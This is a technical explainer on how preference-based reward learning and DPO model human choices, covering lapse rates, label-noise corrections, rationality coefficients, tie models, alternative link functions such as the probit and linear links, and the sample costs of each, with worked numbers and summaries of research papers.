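Suppose a rater picks B by accident in the four-copy comparison. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to B, which is 4.02 under the plain logistic and 2.72 with the lapse rate. With eight copies, the two losses are 8.00 and 2.99. The plain loss keeps growing with D, but the loss with the lapse rate cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.00.

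The slope of the loss matters more for training, because it determines how far one label moves the rewards. Under the plain logistic, the slope for a vote for B rises towards 1 as D grows. With the lapse rate, it peaks at 0.63 when D is about 1.5, then falls to 0.24 at D = 4 and 0.006 at D = 8. A mistaken answer about an obvious pair therefore has almost no effect, but neither does a correct answer that contradicts a confident prediction, so a reward predictor that has become confidently wrong is harder to correct.

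The lapse rate also changes which difference best fits a given choice frequency. If 731 out of 1,000 people pick A, the best-fitting difference is 1.13 instead of 1, and if 881 do, it is 2.49 instead of 2. If more than 95% pick A, no finite difference fits best.

### Smoothing the labels or correcting for flips

Label smoothing applies the same arithmetic to the label instead of the prediction. Replacing y with 0.9y + 0.05 changes the label for a vote for A from 1 to 0.95, and the label for a vote for B from 0 to 0.05. If every vote on a pair goes to A, the best-fitting difference is log 19, or about 2.94. Beyond that point, even another vote for A pulls the difference back down. Smoothing therefore limits the model's confidence, but a wrong vote still pulls on the difference almost as strongly as it would without smoothing.

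A third approach corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels. Researchers have developed it mainly for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a formula for the best policy when training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward of a response y as

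r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy give to the response, and τ is the strength of the penalty (most papers call it β). The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO puts the resulting difference into the usual logistic loss and adjusts the language model directly.

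Suppose an error flips each label with probability ε. A lapse rate of 10% is the same as a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random answers agree with the considered one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for a pair in which the label favours A:

[(1 − ε) × (loss for A) − ε × (loss for B)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the considered answer is A, so a share 1 − ε of the labels favours A and a share ε favours B. The corrected loss, averaged over these labels, equals the plain loss for A. The correction disappears when ε is 0. When ε is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. Label smoothing adds ε times the loss for B, whereas the correction subtracts it.

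The table compares the methods at a 10% lapse rate or the equivalent 5% flip rate. A positive pull moves the difference towards the clip that received the vote.

| Method | Vote for B, D = 1 | Vote for B, D = 4 | Vote for B, D = 8 | Vote for A, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| Lapse rate | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Label smoothing | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.032 |
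| Flip correction | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.074 |

The flip correction makes a wrong vote slightly stronger, so each one does more harm than before. It also makes a correct vote on an obvious pair about four times as strong, and correct votes are much more common, so the errors cancel over many comparisons.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) tested the correction on language models and found that it did significantly better than both ordinary DPO and DPO with label smoothing. One test used Llama-2-7b as the model and GPT-4 as the judge.

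The developer still has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data. It also cites one in which raising the noise rate by 10% could cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Such figures need careful interpretation because the logistic curve already allows for disagreement about close pairs. Two raters who share a reward function and never lapse would still disagree about our clips A and B 39% of the time. Treating all of that disagreement as flipped labels would correct for the same noise twice.

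Some newer methods do not rely on a single flip rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty in the preference probabilities themselves, and reports that its method is more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a separate weight for each comparison. Their language model's win rate did not fall as they raised the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

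Luo and colleagues also prove that, with one label per pair, finding every flipped label among n comparisons requires differences in reward of order log n. A flipped label looks just like a genuine upset, so the differences must be large enough to make genuine upsets unlikely. Among 10,000 comparisons with the same difference D, the logistic model predicts about 10,000 × exp(−D) genuine upsets, which falls below one only when D exceeds 9.2.

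### Steepness and the unit of reward

The lapse rate changes the ends of the curve. The rationality coefficient, β, changes its slope:

P(A over B) = σ(βD).

In the running example, the probability of choosing A is 0.881 with β = 2 and 0.622 with β = 0.5. At β = 0 the person picks each clip with probability 0.5, and as β grows, the probability of picking the clip with the higher return approaches 1.

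β can't be estimated from a single dataset of comparisons, because the formula depends only on β times the reward. A β of 2 with one reward function gives the same probabilities as a β of 1 with every reward doubled. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so developers usually set β to 1. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread, which also removed any effect of the choice of β on their size.

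The coefficient matters once raters differ in consistency. Suppose a careful rater with β = 2 and a hasty one with β = 0.5 want the same things, and each gives half of the answers. Together they pick A 75.2% of the time when D is 1 and 94.0% of the time when D is 4. A single logistic curve would convert these shares into differences of 1.11 and 2.76, making the second difference 2.5 times the first when it should be four times. Separate coefficients would avoid this distortion and give the careful rater's answers more weight. They would not help with raters who want different things ("Cycles and divided populations: choices that one score cannot express").

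A similar problem arises when a system learns from both comparisons and demonstrations. People may be more consistent in one than in the other, and the ratio of the two coefficients determines how much each type of feedback counts.

The coefficient also affects the balance between the reward and the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give two responses and the penalty strength τ is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the best trained policy favours the better response by 2.72 to 1. If the raters' true coefficient is 2 but the developer assumes 1, the learned difference will be 2 and the odds will be 7.39 to 1, so the policy will move further from its reference than the developer intended. In DPO, β and τ appear only as a product, so changing one has the same effect as changing the other.

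### Changing the coefficient from question to question

A person may also be more reliable on some questions than on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods that vary β with the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the question. Its own method varies β with the answer the person chose.

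One of their examples is the Linda problem, a well-known psychology question about a woman with a history of political activism. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, but most people choose it. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability b that a chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias like this one, and then set

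β = σ(k(θ − b)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, for example, an answer with b = 0.1 gets a coefficient of 0.98 and an answer with b = 0.9 gets 0.02. Someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem therefore keeps almost full weight, even though the question itself invites bias.

Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated feedback. They took questions with known answers from a dataset covering 29 types of bias, and paired each correct answer with one that showed the bias. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Training on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on held-out questions from 42.4% to 67.6%. The same training with a fixed or random β lowered it from 42.4% to about 1.7%.

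A fixed coefficient could not have helped, because it rescales every reward equally and the majority's choice still ranks higher. With separate coefficients, the reward model ranks a pair by comparing the total β of the votes on each side. One correct vote with a coefficient near 1 can outweigh three biased votes with coefficients below one third each.

The method depends heavily on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed baseline. For the four types with accuracy below 55%, it rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them. These results are good evidence that a capable judge can correct for known biases in a dataset, but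 much weaker evidence about ordinary feedback, where nobody has a list of the biases or a correct answer for each question. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a separate coefficient for each feature of the task. In one of their tests, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee and has to learn how much a person cares about features such as its distance from a laptop and from people. The score of a trajectory is

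β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ is the amount of each feature, w is how much the person values it, and β is how much attention the person pays to it. Before a query, the robot can tell the person which features it is unsure about. It then sets β to zero for all the others.

Suppose trajectory A scores 2 points higher than B on distance from the laptop and 1 point lower on distance from people. If the person considers both features, D is 1 and the person chooses A with probability 0.731. If the person considers only distance from people, D is −1 and the probability is 0.269. If the robot is wrong about which features the person considered, it could learn the wrong preferences from a sensible answer.

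Merker and colleagues combined these explanations with a new starting estimate of the reward, which discards what earlier demonstrations suggested about neglected features. In simulations, the new starting estimate alone improved the robot's performance by 13.0% on average after five queries, and by 30.8% in the best case. Explanations had mixed effects. When one feature was neglected, they helped at first, but the gain faded because answers about a single feature contain no information about how to balance it against the rest.

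In a study with 12 people, both changes significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries, and they worked better together. Participants found queries with explanations easier to answer but did not significantly prefer them overall. The study measured what the robot learned, not what people looked at, so it supports the attention model only indirectly.

### When some options are nearly the same

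Changing β makes a choice more or less predictable, but it cannot fix the duplicates problem, an error that comes from the set of options. Suppose a robot predicts which way a person will walk around an obstacle, with one route on the left and an equally good one on the right. The logistic model gives each route a probability of 0.5. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the existing one, the version for several options (which roboticists call the Boltzmann model) gives each of the four routes 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved, although the person's situation has hardly changed.

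Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, started from a two-stage rule that economists had proposed. A person first chooses an attribute, such as going right, and then chooses among the options that have it. Identical options count as one in the first stage and share its probability in the second. Routes through space are rarely identical, so the researchers replaced exact matches with a measure of similarity. The probability of a route is proportional to

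exp(R) / (total similarity to all the available routes, including itself).

Each of three identical routes on the right has three times the total similarity of the single route on the left, so the three together count as one route.

An online experiment tested this with 77 people. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For that group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and the new model predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the new model's. However, only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the test could have missed a moderate error in the new model.

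The correction has no effect when there are only two options. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so both scores have the same denominator and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Standard pairwise RLHF therefore doesn't need it. It could matter when raters choose the best of four responses, as in the 2019 language-model work, and some of them are nearly identical.

Bobu and colleagues also used the model to learn from demonstrations on a real robot arm. With one demonstration and a small sample of alternative routes, its inferences were more consistent than the Boltzmann model's in two of three tasks. When they combined the demonstrations of all 12 participants, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

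### Simulated annotators with different faults

Most early tests of preference learning, including those with synthetic labels in 2017, used programs that always picked the clip with the higher return. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with imperfect simulated teachers. Each differs in one respect from the perfect teacher, called the Oracle. The table applies these teachers to the running example.

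| Teacher | Rule | Answer for clips A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher return | A |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic with β = 1 | A, with probability 0.731 |
| Mistake | Flips 10% of the Oracle's answers | A, with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold | None, if the threshold is above 2 |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are close enough | Tie, if the threshold is above 1 |
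| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | A, by 1.81 to 0.90 |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. In the four-legged walking task, labels from the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than perfect ones. Label smoothing did not help with wrong labels, which fits the calculation above, where a wrong label kept most of its effect.

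The reward models in these tests used the plain logistic formula, without the 2017 allowance for random answers, so the Mistake results do not show whether a lapse rate would have helped. The Stoc results are more surprising, because that teacher's answers came from the same kind of formula that the reward model assumed, but having the right curve does not make up for the information that noisy answers lack.

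### A third answer

The 2017 system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, so its model could not predict how often people would call a tie. Statisticians had proposed two extensions of Bradley-Terry that can, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains where each one comes from.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued in 1967 that some judges cannot perceive small differences. In their model, a person declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

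P(A wins) = σ(D − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−D − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps a consequence of Luce's Choice Axiom, that the odds of A winning against B winning should equal exp(D) even when ties are possible. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning (the square root of their product). This gives

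P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D) + 2ν exp(−D/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−D/2) × P(A wins),

where ν controls how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when their extra parameter is zero. Chen and colleagues choose α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half of the time. The table uses the same values.

| D | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
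|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.948, 0.046, 0.006 | 0.776, 0.210, 0.014 |

When one clip is clearly better, ties remain much more common in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model. Throwing ties away is also safe under Davidson's model but not under Rao-Kupper. In the running example, where the true difference is 1, fitting the ordinary logistic to only the decisive answers gives 1 under Davidson's model and 1.47 under Rao-Kupper.

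Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip has the opposite effect. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, it halves every difference, which only changes the scale. Under the Rao-Kupper model, it shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones, turning a difference of 1 into 0.77 and a difference of 4 into 3.51.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives this second distortion for datasets that offer no tie option, assuming that people who see no difference pick at random. It shows that the error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), where θ = exp(α). For θ = 3 the limit is 0.51, which is small next to a difference of 4, but many pairs in real datasets differ by much less.

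Liu and colleagues then corrected for the distortion while training small language models with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has no ties. With θ set to 5, a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version's responses won 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

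It is not clear that ties explain these gains. At θ = 5, two equally good responses should tie two thirds of the time. But when Liu and colleagues had the same two judges mark ties among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). The correction also forces the model to separate preferred and rejected responses by a wider margin, which may help for reasons unrelated to ties. When Liu and colleagues trained on the marked ties directly, the benefit grew with the share of ties in the training data, but they had to raise that share artificially.

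Developers often remove close pairs before DPO training, as the Llama 3 team did. Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

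Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so the slightly higher-scoring translation was labelled the winner and the model was trained to push the two apart. The tie models pull the difference between tied responses towards zero. Policies trained with the tie models performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO without the ties, and stayed closer to the reference policy.

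The tie models were also better at recognising close pairs. In the best Rao-Kupper test, the model trained with ties correctly classified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of tied ones. The model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone correctly classified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. When two translations were almost equal in quality, it usually assigned a near-certain probability to one being preferred.

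Both teams identified ties automatically rather than asking people to mark them. Liu and colleagues used language models. Chen and colleagues used automatic scores for translation and the reward differences from an earlier DPO model for summaries. Their results show that training can make good use of ties once they have been identified, but do not show whether Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's better describes when a person sees no difference.

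## Gaussian and linear curves in place of the logistic

Models that add a lapse rate, a rationality coefficient or an allowance for ties are still built on the logistic function. Some researchers have replaced it, mainly with a Gaussian curve, a straight line or a ratio of returns. Papers call both the line and the ratio "linear", which is confusing.

The Gaussian link, or probit, is Φ(D/s), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve, D is the difference in partial return and s sets how gradual the curve is. The linear link is a straight line that passes through 1/2 and stops at 0 and 1:

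P(A over B) = ½(1 + D), for D between −1 and 1.

The linear score function does not use the difference at all. It keeps the ratio form of the Bradley-Terry model but puts in the returns themselves instead of their exponentials:

P(A over B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)).

The table shows these models' predictions for the running example, where the returns are 2 and 1, and for the longer version, where each clip repeats its pattern four times and the returns are 8 and 4.

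| Model | Returns 2 and 1 | Returns 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Gaussian link, s = 1.7 | 0.722 | 0.991 |
| Linear link | 1 | 1 |
| Linear link, half as steep | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear score function | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Setting s to 1.7 keeps the Gaussian curve within 0.01 of the logistic everywhere. The linear link gives a probability of 1 once one clip leads by one point. Halving its slope to match the logistic's slope at zero brings the probability below 1 for the short clips, but it stays at 1 for the long ones. The linear score function gives the same probability for the short and long clips because the ratios 2 to 1 and 8 to 4 are equal.

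*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists other links that statisticians have used, including the Cauchy and the complementary log-log, and notes that the logistic and the probit are often the most accurate and easiest to implement when the options are close in utility. The Cauchy link has much heavier tails. With a scale of 1, it gives clip A a probability of 0.75 in the short comparison and 0.92 in the long one, so it allows for mistakes on obvious pairs without a separate lapse rate. The complementary log-log link, 1 − exp(−exp(D)), is not symmetric and gives the first of two equal clips a probability of 0.63, which makes little sense unless the order of the clips matters.

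### Gaussian noise and Gaussian beliefs

The probit's main advantage in reward learning is that it works well with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process models the uncertain rewards of any set of trajectories with a joint Gaussian distribution. Similar trajectories have strongly correlated rewards, so an answer about one pair also changes the estimates for other pairs.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues used this approach to teach a robot arm a form of mini-golf with eight targets of different values. A reward function that is a weighted sum would need several features, such as the ball's distance from each target, while the Gaussian process needed only the speed and angle of the shot. Because comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward, the team set the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero.

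The convenience comes from adding two sources of Gaussian uncertainty. If the robot's belief about D is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the predicted probability that the person picks A is

Φ(m / √(s² + v)).

With m = 1 and s = 1.7, this probability is 0.722 if the robot is sure of D, and 0.648 if its belief has a standard deviation of 2. The logistic has no equally simple formula. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses the same result in a system that helps a person choose a language model. The person compares pairs of responses, and the system updates a Gaussian process over how much the person values each model.

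Bıyık and colleagues also used the probit to choose questions. Their robot looks for pairs for which it cannot predict the person's answer but the person should find the choice easy. To find them, it must calculate the expected uncertainty of the answer for many pairs, so it helps to have a formula that makes each prediction quick to compute.

The probit only partly suits Gaussian processes. Once the person has answered a question, the robot's belief is a Gaussian multiplied by a probit curve, and this product is not Gaussian. Both teams handle this with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the belief with a Gaussian centred on its peak and also works with a logistic curve. Bıyık and colleagues adopted the probit as a commonly used model of noisy answers. Their experiments test the flexible reward function, so they are not evidence that a Gaussian curve describes people better than a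 logistic one.

### A link with constant slope

The linear link appears mostly in theoretical work, where Kaufmann and colleagues list it and the logistic as the two most common choices. It is correct if the difference between the noise on the two clips is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Two independent noise terms with the same distribution never have a uniform difference, so the usual account of noisy perception, which assumes such terms, cannot produce this link.

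The linear link is mathematically appealing because a learner that maximises its average win rate against a fixed opponent also maximises its average return. Suppose one policy always produces a clip worth 1, and another produces a clip worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, so both have an average return of 1. Against a clip worth 0, a linear link with a slope of 1/4 gives each policy a 75% chance of winning. Under the logistic, the steady policy wins 73% of the time and the variable one 69%, because the extra gain at 2 does not make up for the loss at 0.

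The linear curve works only while the differences in return stay on the sloping part of the line. Beyond it, the model predicts that people never choose the worse clip. If someone does choose it, that answer has zero probability and infinite loss, so a single mistaken click would rule out the correct reward function. Theorists can avoid the problem by assuming that returns lie in a narrow range. Training on real answers would also require a lapse rate, which is a small fixed chance that a person answers at random.

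### LiRE and the ratio of returns

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposed the linear score function as part of LiRE, a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The returns must be positive for the ratio to be a valid probability. LiRE therefore sets each step's reward to 1 + tanh(f), where f is the output of a neural network and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each reward then lies between 0 and 2.

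With this formula, doubling every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. If we add 1 to each step in the running example, the returns become 5 and 4 and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.667 to 0.556. The ratio model therefore appears to recover the constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave unknown under Bradley-Terry, but the result depends on the assumption that people judge clips by the ratio of their returns. Keeping every reward positive also gives an undiscounted agent a reason to prolong an episode, although this is harmless if all episodes have the same length.

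Under the logistic, a vote changes the step rewards in both clips by the same amount, whereas under the linear score the change in each clip is inversely proportional to its return. In the running example, a vote for A lowers B's rewards twice as much as it raises A's.

LiRE's other component is a ranked list, which the person builds by placing one new clip at a time instead of comparing random pairs. They compare the new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the better or worse half, and so on until it ties with another clip or only one position is left. Every pair in the list then becomes a training example. In the main experiments, this gave about 11 pairs for each answer, although it used only about a quarter as many different clips as random pairs would. The list also shows indirectly how strong a preference is. If C beats B and B beats A, the gap between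 C and A should be the largest.

Choi and colleagues tested the two components separately on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the average success rate over six runs with 500 answers.

| Task | Exponential score, random pairs | Exponential score, ranked lists | Linear score, random pairs | Linear score, ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 9.6% | 12.9% | 36.9% | 67.2% |
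| box-close | 10.3% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 51.5% |
| dial-turn | 50.2% | 65.9% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| lever-pull | 50.5% | 57.9% | 70.2% | 95.7% |

Averaged over these tasks, the ranked lists alone added 10 percentage points, the linear score alone added 19, and the two together added 43. Results on four other tasks varied. On a button task with a wall in the way, the combination had a success rate of 79.1%, while the other versions had 8.3% or less. On sweep-into, the linear score roughly doubled the success rate with or without ranked lists. On sweep and drawer-open, neither component made much difference.

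The linear score did not help every method. When Choi and colleagues added it to Preference Transformer, which uses a more complex reward model, performance fell on three of the four tasks in the table and stayed close to zero on the other. Performance fell on all four tasks with DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. SeqRank, which builds shorter ranked lists, improved greatly on the first two tasks but dropped from 97.1% to 74.3% on lever-pull. Choi and colleagues leave open which score functions suit which methods.

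Some of the advantage also disappears with longer training. After the 300 passes through the data used to train the reward model in the main experiments, LiRE's average success rate over all eight tasks was 74.8% with the linear score and 45.9% with the exponential. After 5,000 passes, the averages were 81.0% and 74.6%, and the exponential was ahead on three tasks. The paper's linear results for the two button tasks are identical, so one of them may be an error. Much of the original gap was probably due to the reward model learning faster with the linear score.

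The answers in these tests came from a program with access to the true reward. It recorded a tie if two 25-step clips differed by less than 12.5 points, on a scale that runs to 250, and otherwise always picked the better clip. Like the synthetic labels in the 2017 experiments, these error-free answers cannot show which formula fits people better. Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on a version of button-press-topdown, in which one team member gave 200 answers for each collection method. The linear score raised LiRE's success rate from 78.3% to 90.7%. This is encouraging for the method, but one person's answers on one task are very little evidence of how people compare clips.

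### When a ratio is the same as an exponent

Choi and colleagues suggest that the linear score improves results because it has the same effect as exponentiating the reward learned with the exponential score, which widens the gaps between the best clips. Suppose the data imply that each of four ranked clips beats the next by 10 to 1. With the exponential score, their returns are evenly spaced, 2.3 points apart. With the linear score, they could be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The gap between the top two clips is then 100 times the gap between the bottom two, so the agent has much more to gain from the best behaviour.

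The equivalence holds when each segment gets a single score, r. Applying a linear score function to exp(r) then gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The two versions predict the same choices, but agents trained on them may behave differently. An agent that maximises the expected value of r is indifferent between a certain score of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. With exp(r) as the reward, it prefers the gamble, which averages 4.19, to the certain option, which scores 2.72.

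The equivalence generally fails when a segment's return is a sum over steps, because adding the exponentials of the step rewards doesn't give the exponential of their sum. In the running example, exponentiating clip A's step rewards of 1, 0, 1 gives 2.72, 1, 2.72, and exponentiating the other clip's 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 2.72, 1. The sums are 6.44 and 4.72, so the linear score gives clip A a probability of 0.577 instead of the logistic's 0.731.

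Changing the step rewards cannot make the linear score match the exponential one. For example, if three-step clips contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 good steps, each worth 1, and the remaining steps are worth 0, the exponential score gives them strengths in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 7.39 : 20.1. Under the linear score, each extra good step must add the same amount, so it cannot produce these ratios. LiRE sums over 25 steps, so it differs from Bradley-Terry in its preference model as well as in how it scales the reward.

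### Any increasing function

The exponential and linear scores are two cases of a general formula,

P(A over B) = g(r(A)) / (g(r(A)) + g(r(B))),

where g can be any positive, increasing function. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) extends its method to this family. The method, preference matching, aims for a language model that gives each response with the same probability that people would choose it, so that a minority's preference does not vanish from the output. To achieve this, it adds a term to the reward that depends on the probabilities the policy gives to its responses.

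The right term to add to the reward depends on g. Suppose people choose between two responses in the ratio 2 to 1. If g is exponential, the rewards are log 2 and 0. Adding the policy's entropy (a standard measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) then gives a best policy with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which matches people's choices. If g is linear, we can scale the rewards to 2/3 and 1/3. The term from the paper's equation is then minus half the sum of the squared probabilities, and the best policy is again 2/3 and 1/3. Adding entropy to the linear rewards instead would give 0.58 and 0.42, which is too even.

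The paper leaves open which g best fits human preferences. Pairwise choices cannot show this if each response has a single score that the reward model can set freely. Any g gives the Bradley-Terry model with log g(r) as the score, so a flexible network can make the same predictions by learning a different r. The choice of g can be tested if the model adds up rewards over steps, as LiRE does, or restricts r in some other way. Data can in principle distinguish the Gaussian and linear links from the logistic, because odds do not multiply along a chain of comparisons under the Gaussian and linear links.

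Changing the loss can also address reward collapse, in which a reward model trained on people's rankings of several responses gives every prompt the same spread of scores. Training usually maximises the sum of U(difference in score) over all the pairs in a ranking, where U is the logarithm of the logistic function. If each prompt has four responses, all scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately, this sum is largest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0 for every prompt. A request for a poem, with four decent answers, then gets the same scores as a factual question with one right answer. Replacing U with a plain logarithm gives 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0, but they are still the same for every prompt. One proposed remedy is therefore to use a different U for different kinds of prompt.

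### The price of a flat curve

The choice of link also affects how much data a learner needs. A learner can infer little about the size of D from answers about very lopsided pairs, as in the risky-action example, because the curve is nearly flat there. This saturation is worse for some links than others.

For a single pair, the information in one label is the link's squared slope divided by p(1 − p), and the number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to that information. The table shows roughly how many labels are needed to estimate D with a standard error of 0.1.

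| Link | D = 1 | D = 4 | D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 510 | 5,700 | 300,000 |
| Gaussian, s = 1.7 | 520 | 4,300 | 9.5 million |
| Linear, half as steep | 300 | Impossible | Impossible |

The number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward difference D grows roughly as exp(D) with the logistic curve, and eventually much faster with the Gaussian, because its tails are thinner. Replacing the logistic with a probit therefore makes saturation worse for very lopsided pairs.

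Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, show how the slope enters a guarantee for a whole learning algorithm. They assume a generalised linear model, in which a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features and people's choices follow the logistic function of the difference in score. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score does not have to be a sum over steps. In each of T rounds, the learner runs two policies and finds out which trajectory the person prefers. The guarantee limits the learner's total shortfall, which is how far its policies' scores fall below the best policy's, summed over all rounds.

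The slope enters the bound on the shortfall through κ, the largest value of 1/slope over the differences that can occur. If the learner also has to discover how the environment responds to its actions, the bound grows in proportion to κd√T, plus terms that depend on the size of the environment. Pacchiano and colleagues treat κ as a constant in their main results, which is reasonable if scores vary little. But κ is 57 when differences can reach 4, and 2,983 when they can reach 8. The bound on the average shortfall per round is proportional to κ/√T, so when κ is 53 times larger, reaching the same bound takes about 2,800 times as many rounds. A learner may do much better than this upper bound in practice.

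### Comparing with a better opponent

Pacchiano and colleagues' κ depends on the largest difference that could occur, even though a learner can choose which pairs to ask about. In online RLHF, the language model keeps generating new responses for people to compare during training. All earlier guarantees for this setting under the Bradley-Terry model grew exponentially with R_max, the range of possible rewards, and previous researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor by choosing which pairs to ask about.

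The exponential comes from converting errors in probability into errors in reward. To a first approximation,

error in reward ≈ error in probability / slope of the link.

The curve's slope is tiny when one response is much better than the other. Several earlier algorithms made such pairs common by comparing the current model's response with one from the reference policy. As the model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels stop showing how to improve it further.

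Suppose the best possible response is worth 8, the current model's response is worth 6, and the reference policy's response is worth 0. The best response would beat the reference 99.97% of the time, and the current one would beat it 99.75% of the time. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 4,800 labels for each response. Against a response worth 5, the two would win 95% and 73% of the time, and about 40 labels each would be enough.

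Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a response is at most 1 point better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 × R_max times its shortfall in win rate against that opponent. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore trains the model in stages. In each stage, the model learns to beat a fixed opponent, then becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even against a poor opponent, a stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough. Within each stage, the algorithm has the model try responses that might have a high win rate, whereas earlier methods favoured ones that might have a high reward.

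The number of labels required grows as R_max⁷, the first polynomial bound for this problem. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and the paper extends it to more general cases. If we ignore all other factors, R⁷ is still larger than exp(R) until R reaches about 21.5, where the logistic predicts that the worst response will beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. Chen and colleagues argue that very large ranges are realistic because some questions have only one correct answer, which people should almost always prefer. Whether that calls for a huge reward or a lapse rate is a modelling choice ("Near-certain preferences and the identity mapping").

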